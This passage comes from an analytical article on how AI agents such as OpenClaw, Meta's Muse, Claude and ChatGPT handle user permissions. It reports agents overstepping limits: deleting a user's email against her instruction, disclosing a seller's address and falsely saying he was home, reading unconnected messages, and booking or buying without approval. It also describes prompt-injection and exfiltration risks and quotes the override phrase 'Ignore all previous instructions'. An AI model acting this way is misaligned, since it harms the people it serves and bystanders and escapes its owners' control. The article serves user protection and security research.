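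News reports disagree about how much the agent deleted, and Yue's post gives no number. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number in the hundreds, as does the AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The headline of LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* refers to the "entire inbox", but its text describes hundreds of emails "deleted and archived", and archived emails still exist. Yue's own words support a narrower account, in which the agent was rapidly deleting mail against her instruction until she reached the computer.

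The Meta executive said in follow-up posts that she had run the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks and that it had gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. When somebody asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she answered "Rookie mistake tbh".

The access she gave the agent, not those weeks, determined what it could do to her real mail. Her instruction to confirm was no more binding than the model's standing instructions, which OpenClaw's developers call "soft guidance only". In their design, firm limits come from tool settings, command approvals, sandboxing and lists of approved senders. Letting the agent read and sort mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox whether or not the model followed her instruction.

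The agent apologised afterwards and promised that "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, the promise was generated text and did not change the agent's access. Yue called the episode her own mistake and did not describe an attack, but an agent following instructions in a stranger's email would have had the same access.

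### A guide for non-technical users

Government agencies in several countries had warned about agents of this kind by the time Zheng and colleagues published their guide in June 2026. They argue that most security research is of little use to non-technical readers, and they offer seven steps:

1. Run OpenClaw under a standard user account, never an administrator's, and preferably on a separate device or rented server.
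2. Install plugins only from ClawHub, and scan them with a tool called Skill Vetter.
3. Turn on the sandbox for browsing, and be suspicious of any action the agent proposes right after reading outside content.
4. Back up important files, and require confirmation before risky operations.
5. Keep keys out of the chat, and store them in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs.
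6. Pay for the language model in advance, so that spending stops when the credit runs out.
7. Back up before updating, and wait three to five days unless the update fixes a security problem.

The paper reports no test with users and leaves such studies to future work. It also reports no test of the accompanying skill, which applies key settings automatically. So it is unknown whether a newcomer can follow the steps, or how much they would reduce the agent's reach. A fair trial would have beginners set up OpenClaw with and without the guide, then compare what each agent can open and what its owner believes it can open.

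Some of the advice is sound even without a trial. A separate account or device limits access to local files, and prepaid credit caps the bill, without relying on the model's judgement. But a separate device doesn't limit access to online accounts. If the owner connects their usual mailbox, the agent can reach the same messages from a rented server as from a laptop. Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the conversation, but an agent that can run shell commands can usually print it.

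The advice on skills is weaker. Zheng and colleagues send readers to ClawHub and to an automated scanner, Skill Vetter, which is itself downloaded from ClawHub. The figures they cite suggest that a single scanner misses much of what others flag. They also offer a companion skill on their own website, which readers can install only by breaking the guide's second step. The guide also advises requiring confirmation but doesn't name a setting that enforces it, which a newcomer needs to know because Yue did ask for confirmation.

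### Does local control help careful users?

OpenClaw has a reasonable defence against these criticisms, because a careful user can inspect and restrict it without waiting for a vendor. Anyone can read its code, and its settings and transcripts are on the user's own disk. Its developers document where it stores credentials. They also supply an audit command that warns about exposed gateways, loose file permissions and risky tool settings, and a strict configuration that blocks shell commands and file access.

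Pirch and colleagues tested the protections in OpenClaw and three similar agents. Several failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and running the agents securely required detailed knowledge of the system. In all four agents, the software that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text. An operating system normally separates the two so that a program can't bypass its own restrictions. The researchers also found that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, so openness may make the agents more secure over time as outsiders find and repair these flaws.

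A careful user can also set a limit that has no effect. According to OpenClaw's developers, the audit checks for several such cases. A user may fill in the sandbox settings but leave the sandbox off. A list of forbidden commands may match only the exact names of OpenClaw's own operations, not the text of shell commands. One agent's settings may override a general "minimal" tool profile. The audit's automatic repair is deliberately narrow and does not turn on the sandbox or command approvals.

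The audit covers only the list of what the agent has been granted. It doesn't search the owner's documents for passwords or work out which other accounts could be reset through the owner's mailbox. Even when the owner controls the agent locally, whatever it reads goes to the company that supplies the language model, unless the model also runs on the owner's computer.

Add-ons can set firmer limits. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with rules for files and network connections, and asks the operator before allowing contact with a host that isn't on the approved list. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists GitHub and Telegram among the services allowed by default. The agent can send text to other people through both, so an owner worried about exfiltration would have to remove them. Removing Telegram would cut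 off anyone who uses it to talk to the agent.

The defence therefore holds for people who know what to look for. They can see and change things that users of a closed product such as Muse, which Meta modelled on OpenClaw, have to accept as the vendor provides them. A newcomer can limit the agent more simply by running it on a separate computer with new accounts than by using any of these settings, but without access to the owner's mailbox, the agent can't sort their mail.

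## Meta's Muse and per-app permissions

Muse, which Meta released on 8 September 2026, makes many of the choices that OpenClaw leaves to its owner. It is a personal agent for people with no technical experience. They talk to it in its own app or through WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, shop and haggle for them. By mid-November it had more than 10 million downloads, according to *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times.

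### What the design enforces and what it shows

Meta (2026) says in its launch announcement that each user gets a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that no other user's agent can reach. Muse works there with its own browser, files and command line. The same machine stores the user's data and the credentials for any service they connect. Users choose which apps to connect and how much access Muse gets to each, so they can let it read their mail without letting it send any. They can also limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*.

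A second program on the machine, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers it. If one does, the action goes ahead without a prompt. Otherwise Sentinel blocks it or asks the user. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says the agent "can't override" Sentinel. Approval requests go to the user without passing through the model, to guard against prompt injection.

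| Part of the design | What it enforces | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Other people's agents can't reach this user's data | The built-in browser while Muse works |
| App permissions | Which apps Muse connects to, and whether it may only read or also send | The choice for each app, and the permissions already approved |
| Credential storage | Muse can use a password without seeing it | Nothing that would let them check this |
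| Sentinel | Outbound actions need a matching permission or the user's approval | A request if no permission covers the action, and no prompt if one does |
| Activity log | Nothing | What Muse has done and plans to do |

Users open the log and the list of approved permissions by tapping Muse's avatar, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that summarised Meta's design documents. Together they show what Muse has been granted and what it has used, but not everything it can reach.

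Hiding passwords from the model prevents one kind of theft, because an injected instruction can't make Muse repeat a password it has never seen. But this doesn't limit what Muse can do once it has access to a service, and it protects only what the user enters as a credential. A password in an old email isn't hidden, because it is ordinary text, like the PocketOS token that was in an unrelated file.

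Users have to take most of this on trust. Meta's policies forbid its staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but David Singleton, the lab's vice president of engineering for consumer products, told Wired that they technically could. At launch, Meta promised to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. This would protect against snooping by Meta, but not against an agent sending the wrong thing to the wrong person.

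Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions; Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase. It doesn't ask at every step because its designers worried that people who see constant prompts start approving all of them. An earlier permission therefore often takes the place of a prompt, so whether the user meant to allow an action depends largely on what they thought that permission covered.

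### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September, including one for a $15 Logitech keyboard. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address* describes the screenshots he posted afterwards. Muse told a buyer where to collect the keyboard, and the conversation included Robb's address. The buyer said he would try to come that night between 8 and 10 p.m. and would message first.

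According to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer arrived at about 9:15 and messaged several times. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to him in Robb's name, offered another day, and only then told Robb what had happened.

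Robb complained that Muse had also agreed to a lowball price. On another item, it seemingly suggested that he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error when the Associated Press asked about it, but defended Muse's handling of permissions. Singleton wrote that when the company looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

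Both were partly right. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Robb went through the records with Meta's team and then added that Muse had offered him, during set-up, one-time or permanent permission to message Marketplace buyers. He had chosen "Allow Always". Muse then replied to buyers from a template that contained the pickup address he had entered. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story, says instead that the address was in his Marketplace profile. In both accounts, he had supplied it himself. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

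Meta's review found no breach of Robb's privacy settings, according to SMARTmania, and Robb said the company promised to explain the permission more clearly. The main facts are well supported. Robb published the messages, and EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that the Guardian also reviewed messages from the exchange. Robb also confirmed the standing approval, even though it weakened his complaint. It is less certain how clearly the prompt described that approval, but the promise to improve the explanation suggests it was not clear enough.

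### What "Allow Always" covered

Robb let Muse hold his address and send messages without asking him. Neither decision alone would have brought a stranger to his door. If Muse had needed approval for each message, Robb would have seen the pickup arrangement before the buyer did, and without the address, Muse could not have given it out.

Permission to put the address in those messages is separate. Robb didn't think he had given it, but Meta's software treated it as implied by the other two permissions.

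Meta's controls separate reading from sending, which would not have helped here, because Robb did want Muse to send messages. He needed a distinction between kinds of message. If a permission covers replies on Marketplace in general, all of these are the same operation:

- confirming that the keyboard is still for sale;
- accepting a price;
- giving the pickup address;
- telling the buyer that the seller is at home.

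If Sentinel worked as Meta describes, it would have matched each of these replies to Robb's standing approval and let it through. The permission system could therefore work correctly and still produce the result he objected to.

A rule that blocked all sharing of addresses would make pickup sales impossible. Robb would probably have given this buyer his address himself once they had agreed on a time. A more useful permission would let Muse answer questions freely but require approval before it agreed to a price or a pickup. The seller would see about one prompt per sale. Axios reports that Meta's design includes permissions limited to one transaction, but Robb reportedly saw a choice between once and always. Those options differ in how long the permission lasts, but Robb misunderstood what it allowed.

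In Meta's defence, Robb had asked an agent to handle his sales and had given it a pickup address, so it's not surprising that the agent arranged a pickup. Asking him about every reply would have defeated the purpose of using an agent. But Meta had told users in its announcement that Muse checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Someone who had read that could reasonably expect Muse to check before giving their home address to a stranger. Robb had switched off the check for this kind of message by choosing "Allow Always", apparently without realising it.

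Robb could have found the arrangement in the activity log, but only if he had thought to look before the evening. Even then, he could not have undone the disclosure, because the buyer already had the address. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

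### An ordinary buyer

The buyer wanted a keyboard, asked the usual questions and drove 30 minutes to collect it, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. He was not attacking anyone, but all of Willison's conditions for data theft were present, because Muse held private information, read a stranger's messages and could answer them.

A burglar who wanted the addresses of people selling expensive things could have asked the same questions. Filtering hostile messages would not have protected Robb, because defences against prompt injection detect text meant to take over the agent, and "where do I pick it up?" is not that kind of text. The danger came from what Muse was allowed to answer, so a rule requiring Robb to approve each pickup would have worked whether the person asking was a burglar or a customer.

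The false reply that Robb was at home kept the buyer waiting, but a true one would also have been risky, because it would have told a stranger that the owner of a known address was out. In its message to Robb, Muse proposed to stop the automatic replies from claiming that he was home when it couldn't verify this. That would make the replies more accurate, but a seller may not want an agent to tell strangers where he is at all.

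The buyer also had no reliable way to know which messages came from a person. Robb suggested labelling automatic messages "Sent By Muse". A buyer who saw that label under "Yep I'm here!" might have asked for better confirmation before setting off or waiting in the dark. The two men later made up, and the buyer bought something else from him.

### Did Muse read a writer's texts without permission?

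Robb knew that Muse could use his Marketplace account. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, recalls explicitly choosing not to give Muse his messages, but it seemed to have access to them anyway. In September, he was texting his podcast co-host about the new iPhones when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. It also pointed out a message from his editor.

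When Aten asked how it knew, Muse answered that its Mac app had seen incoming notifications and that it wasn't reading the messages themselves. Aten then found that a feature for syncing his Messages database was switched on and had reached row 187,462. He said he didn't know how many messages that row number represented, but it suggests access to much more than a few recent notifications.

According to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*, Meta's Andy Stone replied that Muse can read a Mac's messages only if the user turns on both Muse's own Messages connector and Full Disk Access. Full Disk Access is an Apple setting that lets an app such as a backup service read everything on the computer. Aten said he had enabled neither setting. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* concluded that it was unclear how Muse had got into the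 database.

Muse evidently had information about the conversation, since its suggestion matched it. The claim that it copied Aten's message history is weaker because it depends on his interpretation of the sync counter. The claim that he never allowed it also depends on his memory of the set-up. Stone described how the product should work, but that doesn't explain the counter. Muse's own explanation is generated text, so it can't confirm or refute either claim.

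Reuters later found that Muse can read messages by other routes. A Meta employee had complained that it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had not connected. With staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, Reuters tried to reproduce this on three kinds of device. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* summarises the results:

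| Device | Result | How Muse got the text |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Read Signal messages | Permission to see the phone's notifications |
| Mac | Read Signal messages | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
| iPhone | Blocked | None |

Muse read Signal messages that the device had already decrypted for its owner, without breaking Signal's encryption. It used permissions from the initial set-up rather than the connectors through which Meta normally links apps. These tests don't explain Aten's sync counter, but they show that refusing to connect a messaging app is not enough to keep its contents from Muse.

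Accounts differ on how deliberately users grant such permissions. One Meta employee told colleagues that Muse was set up by default to see notifications on Android. Google said that users have to grant this access deliberately, and Meta said that Muse uses only permissions that people explicitly grant. These statements may all be true, since a new user can tap "allow" to make the agent useful without thinking of the private messages that will appear in notifications. The permission covers every app that sends notifications, so a user who checks only the apps connected to Muse may never realize that it can see notifications from Signal.

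On 2 October Apple announced that it would require more explicit action from users before an app gets Full Disk Access. A test version of macOS on 16 November separated accessibility access from broader control of the device. But permissions granted earlier stay in force, so the change doesn't by itself protect someone who set up Muse in September. Google is considering changes too. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants developers to be able to block agents from their apps.

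Such a rule would also protect people who never installed Muse. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's texts also reads what friends and family wrote, whether or not they agreed to it. Aten's co-host and editor were in that position.

### Exposed photos and other internal reports

There is much less evidence for the report about iCloud photos. On launch day, Katie Paul of Reuters described internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse. One employee wrote that the agent had got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Paul doesn't say who could see the photos or which guardrail failed, and Meta did not comment on the incident. There is good evidence that an employee reported the problem but little evidence about the problem itself,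 and no fix has been reported.

Meta had already delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the extra work had brought Muse to the "minimum bar" for release. Meta later told Ars Technica that employees use different versions from the public, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026), so the photo flaw may never have reached customers. But the tests with Signal worked outside Meta, so the difference in versions can't explain every problem.

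TechRadar also mentions a security researcher who found that Muse could be manipulated into sending voice recordings and other data to a hacker's server. The article doesn't describe the method or include a response from Meta, so the claim is hard to assess. It would matter where the data was sent from, because a transfer from the cloud machine should have needed Sentinel's approval, while one from the user's own phone or computer might not have passed through Sentinel.

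In another report, Tom's Hardware warned that Muse could run commands on its server and had revealed the type of processor. This seems less serious than it sounds, because Meta gave Muse a command line on purpose and software inside a virtual machine can normally identify the processor. Neither ability shows that Muse escaped from its own machine.

By November, employees were also reporting actions that a permission prompt should have prevented. One said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly signed his dog up for premium insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. In its announcement, Meta had said that Muse checks with the user before certain actions, including purchases. The posts don't show whether Sentinel failed to display a prompt, an earlier approval covered the purchase, or the employee approved it without reading closely.

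Sometimes employees couldn't tell whether Muse had accessed any data. One employee received what looked like balances from two bank accounts in the middle of messages about fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. Meta attributed many such messages to hallucination, in which a model makes up plausible information, and said it had fixed the problem. A member of its AI team blamed instructions that pushed Muse to write to users between sessions. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were invented or came from another user. To find out, the employee would have needed a record of the data Muse opened before writing the message.

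## What five commercial agents tell users about permissions

Muse surprised both Robb and Aten, who thought they knew what they had allowed. It is rarely clear from a customer's story whether the user misremembered a setting or the product failed to apply it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, avoided that problem by choosing the settings themselves and recording what followed. In late May and early June 2026 they tried Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, along with three OpenAI products: ChatGPT's ordinary chat, its agent mode, and Codex, a coding agent.

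Michael and Roesner started each agent with a new account in a clean browser window or virtual machine and looked through its menus. They gave the chatbots access only to a Gmail account made for the experiment, and the desktop agents access only to one local folder. They then set a task, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated it in a new session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and tried the task again.

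| Agent | What the user could set | What the user could see | What the user could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Prompts for some actions under "Needs approval" | A tool, by blocking it |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, such as reading or deleting files | A request for access, with a misleading warning about how long it lasts | No folder access already given to a session |
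| ChatGPT chat | No approval in advance | A prompt for every action that needs permission | Nothing to withdraw, since approvals don't carry over |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing | No permission prompts | Nothing |
| Codex | Approval by the user or automatic review, for the whole session | Which of the two is on | Automatic review, at any time |

Most vendors rely on controls of this kind. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked for written policies, approval prompts and scope settings in 21 agents on the market by April 2026. They found each type of control in 14 to 16 of the agents.

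### An approval that nobody gave

With Claude set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner expected a prompt before it created an email draft, but it created the draft without one. The browser's console, a developer log that few customers open, recorded the request with the value "approvalRequired: false". The researchers concluded that a language model had reviewed the action instead of the user.

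When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. That answer is generated text, like the PocketOS agent's confession, but the console entry is separate evidence that the software skipped the prompt. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

A user who chooses "Needs approval" can't tell which actions the reviewing model will let through, and the other two settings allow everything or nothing, so no setting guarantees a prompt. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a prompt would have added little in this case, because the researchers had asked for an email and a draft reaches nobody until someone sends it.

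ChatGPT's automatic check, by contrast, blocked a harmless action. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that began with "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase common in prompt injections. It refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks. The refusal also overrode the user's choice, but it reduced what the agent could do rather than expanding it, as a mistaken approval would.

Anthropic's help page of 31 August 2026 listed the same three settings as the 19 June version, although the menus leading to them had changed. An organisation's owners can choose the settings for everyone, and individual users can't override them. An owner who wants an assistant to search mail but never send it can therefore block the sending tool. Michael and Roesner report no case in which Claude used a blocked tool, so blocking it is safer than relying on prompts.

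Companies that supply connectors also promise their own customers that Claude will ask for approval. Rentman, whose software manages equipment, crews and invoices, offers Claude 55 tools and calls the middle permission setting "Ask every time". On its help page, it tells customers that Claude "must pause and explicitly request your approval". Michael and Roesner tested Gmail, not Rentman, so Rentman's promise may hold, but customers who read it have no reason to check.

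A user can also change what "Needs approval" means by turning on another feature. In *Claude*, a short set-up guide for developers, Hartherz warns that the setting counts as permission in Auto Mode, where a model decides on approvals. The guide is a weak source by itself, but a user could easily choose "Needs approval", turn on Auto Mode months later and still expect to be asked.

### Old sessions, remote browsers and automatic review

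Claude Cowork starts each new session without the folder permissions of earlier ones. But the old sessions remain in the app's history and still have their access when the user reopens them. Cowork's warning had suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it inside the app, so users had to use the operating system's controls, where available, or uninstall Cowork. Leftover access matters because a hostile document can exploit it, as a demonstration of file theft through Cowork showed. Moving sensitive files out of the folder would at least limit what an old session can open.

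ChatGPT's agent mode gave the model a browser on a remote computer, and users could not set permissions for it. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat required approval for such actions. A user familiar with the chat could therefore have wrongly expected agent mode to ask first.

According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, as of late August 2026, users can approve one action or all future actions on a website. On some sites Claude must ask before every action, and those prompts also appear when Cowork uses the browser. Approving all future actions on a site has the same weakness as the "Allow Always" option that Robb chose in Muse.

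Codex was the most open about automatic review. The setting was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. But it applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't let the reviewing model decide on file edits and still decide on network access themselves.

These walkthroughs covered only a few permissions, and the products' internal workings are secret. Vendors also change the products quickly. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) reported that connectors in both ChatGPT and Claude asked for permission once, when the user linked a service, and then ran without further prompts. Six months later both chatbots were prompting for individual actions, so a user's correct understanding of the earlier design would have been out of date.

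### When the screen and the grant differ

Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, which found coarse permissions and missing or deceptive ways to revoke them. It also found that the authorisation a user chooses on screen can differ from the one the underlying system applies.

Zhu and colleagues compared the actions that connectors offered in ChatGPT and Claude with the permissions the connectors requested from the outside service. Six connectors requested more permissions than they needed. The table counts API methods, the separate operations a service offers to other programs.

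| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT advertised its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions also covered changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested nothing extra. In Google Drive, the extra access came from an optional permission to modify and delete files.

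A surplus permission does not by itself let the model delete mail, because the connector may offer no tool for doing so. The permission matters if somebody steals the token or the vendor later adds such a tool. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that the service would not detect the change in either case, because it can't distinguish between actions that the token's scope permits.

The opposite is also possible, where the settings on screen are stricter than the access the service has granted. In Hartherz's guide, the user connects a service with full permissions and then blocks the write and delete tools in Claude. Claude's settings page would show that connection as read-only, even though the service had granted much more. To find out what the token permits, an operator has to check with the service.

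### Why 21 proposed systems fall short

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 dating from 2024 to 2026, all of which let individual users influence the policy, meaning the rules for what an agent may do. They compared how each system lets a user state a policy, derives internal rules from it, and enforces those rules.

Six systems accept a policy in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always" or "once". Others use labels for private and public data, structured rules or program code. Five don't ask the user for a policy and have a model predict one from the request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead predict it from a user's earlier decisions.

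Nine systems use the policy exactly as the user entered it. Most of the others use a model to translate or predict the policy, which can introduce errors before enforcement begins. Twelve systems enforce the policy with ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Others use a second model to judge whether an action complies, or have a model write the code that checks it.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, a policy in formal terms, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer to the same request. They concluded that no system fully achieved all three. The qualities are hard to combine. Users can easily write a policy in ordinary language, but something, usually a model, has to turn it into precise rules. A formal language avoids the translation, but users have to learn it. If the system asks the user to decide each case, enforcement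 can be firm without translation or a formal language, but the user has to do more work.

Sharma and Grossman's AC4A came close. Users can describe permissions in ordinary language, but Michael and Roesner found no concrete formal definition behind its resource types. Its enforcement also depends on functions that outside developers supply, which might themselves call a model. PRUDENTIA also came close, with formal labels and firm enforcement, but it prompts the user too often.

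The conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the review lists FORGE under all three qualities. FORGE accepts ordinary language, uses a formal policy language and enforces policies with code, which may call a model only if the user's policy tells it to. Perhaps FORGE doesn't "fully" achieve one of the three, but the review names AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest, rather than FORGE. Michael and Roesner consider the combination technically achievable.

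The commercial agents were better than most of the proposals at letting users alter or revoke a permission later. Only six of the 21 systems clearly allow this, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

### One booking under AC4A

Suppose the owner of the garden-design firm asks an agent to find a free hour in June 2026 and book a client visit on the 29th. An ordinary OAuth scope would cover every date, but an AC4A permission specifies the date.

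Sharma and Grossman have the application's developer arrange its data as a tree. In the calendar, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action: "read", "create" or "write", which includes changing and deleting. The owner would grant two permissions:

- read, for Year(2026)::Month(June);
- create, for Year(2026)::Month(June)::Day(29).

When the agent calls the calendar, AC4A intercepts the call. A *permission function* written by the developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then takes the needed part of the calendar and subtracts the grants for the same action one at a time, using another function from the developer:

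*R*₀ = {need}

*R*ᵢ = everything left after subtracting grant *i* from each item in *R*ᵢ₋₁

AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover every action the call needs. A search of June succeeds, but AC4A blocks a search that runs into July because the permissions don't cover July. The agent can create an event on the 29th, but it can't delete an existing appointment to make room, because deleting requires "write" permission, which it lacks. When AC4A blocks a call, it shows the owner the missing permission they would have to add.

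AC4A hides forbidden parts of a web page from an agent that uses a browser. Somebody has to list those parts, and anything missing from the list stays visible. The browser version can also need broader permissions for the same job. In Sharma and Grossman's sample configuration for Outlook's calendar, the "New event" button requires permission to create events in any year. The "Save" button requires "write" permission on the chosen day, which also allows the agent to delete that day's other appointments.

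Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking with Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could read the calendar for June but not July, and with read-only permission it could not add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but AC4A blocked the purchase until the user allowed that particular flight, and then blocked access to the credit card. The same permissions worked through the API and the browser. These were demonstrations with requests chosen to cross a boundary, so they show that AC4A works in those cases but not how often it would fail in ordinary use.

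AC4A's greatest practical weakness, according to Sharma and Grossman, is that someone must write and maintain the descriptions of each application. If a description wrongly treats a search through mid-February as a search of January, AC4A will enforce the mistake. A permission also lasts until the owner removes it, so an agent allowed to move one appointment could later use the same permission to delete another on the same day. The owner can also give up control by choosing "YOLO" mode, in which a model grants the missing permissions itself. Sharma and Grossman consider that mode suitable only for experiments or when a later audit is enough.

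### The same booking under MiniScope

MiniScope works with the scopes that services already offer. Before acting, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that permits the plan and asks the user to approve any new scopes. It keeps the real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the approved scopes.

Choosing scopes is hard because several can permit the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods can be called under more than one scope. Scope names are also a poor guide, because the scope for reading events permits fewer methods than the one for reading *public* events.

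Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an integer linear program, a search for the cheapest combination of yes-or-no decisions. For every scope *v*, the variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it does not. The problem is to

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ over all scopes *v*,

subject to Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 for every planned call, where the second sum includes only scopes that permit that call, directly or through a narrower scope they contain.

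MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits. The condition requires at least one selected scope to permit each call. Scopes the user has already granted stay selected, with their variables fixed at 1, and MiniScope looks for the smallest addition to them.

The booking needs one call to check for a free hour and another to create an event. In a simplified calendar with invented costs, the owner could grant any of three scopes. "See availability" permits only the first call, while "Manage events" and "Full access" permit both.

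| Scopes selected | Permit both calls? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| See availability | No | 2 |
| Manage events | Yes | 9 |
| See availability and Manage events | Yes | 11 |
| Full access | Yes | 37 |

MiniScope selects "Manage events". Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would have resulted in two scopes at a cost of 11, perhaps adding access to colleagues' free hours that the booking did not require. But "Manage events" does not restrict dates, so an agent with that scope could change an appointment in December, which AC4A would have blocked.

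MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within an approved scope, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, but it can catch an attack that needs a new scope. In their example, the user asks the agent to answer an email that contains a malicious instruction to delete the message afterwards. Deletion requires a broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user to approve it, and the user can refuse. The defence fails if the user approves the request without reading it or has already chosen "Always allow" for that scope.

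To test MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues had language models invent requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared the permissions MiniScope chose with those chosen by models told to pick the fewest. The commercial models matched MiniScope in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. The models did worse when scopes overlapped or a task involved several applications. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

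That comparison used MiniScope's own answer as the standard, so the result measures how well models solve its optimisation problem, not whether the problem captures what users consider least risky. The evidence on user effort is also indirect, because it comes from a simulation with no real participants. Over three simulated months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits.

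Choosing the scope that permits the fewest methods can also favour the wrong one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient scope permits 286 methods, some of which can change data, while another permits 565 but is read-only. Counting methods selects the first, although an owner worried about another incident like PocketOS might prefer the read-only scope.

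Neither scope contains the other, so there is no single smallest choice. Xu found the same problem in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's published permissions and in 29.8–33.3% of those built from Microsoft's. Those tasks come from the structure of the permission tables, so the rates for real work may differ. MiniScope lets developers replace its cost formula, but someone still has to decide which risk matters more. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

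### What an operator would learn

AC4A shows the operator more. Its dashboard lists the active permissions, and its log records when someone created or removed a permission and when the agent used it. The owner of the garden-design firm could see that the agent is allowed to read the June calendar and create events on the 29th, and could check whether it tried anything else. However, if two permissions overlap, the agent may still have access through one after the other is removed.

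MiniScope mainly narrows what the agent can do. Users can review and change the scopes they have granted, and the prompts include the service's own short descriptions. MiniScope's optimisation method also exposed the surplus permissions in the ChatGPT and Claude connectors, so an administrator could use the method to audit a connector before allowing it.

AC4A and MiniScope cover only the services they control, so neither shows everything the agent can reach. If the agent can also run commands and finds a calendar key in an old script, it can call the calendar directly, without going through either system. The dashboard would still list two permissions for June, and the log would not include the call.

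## What users understand and what they approve

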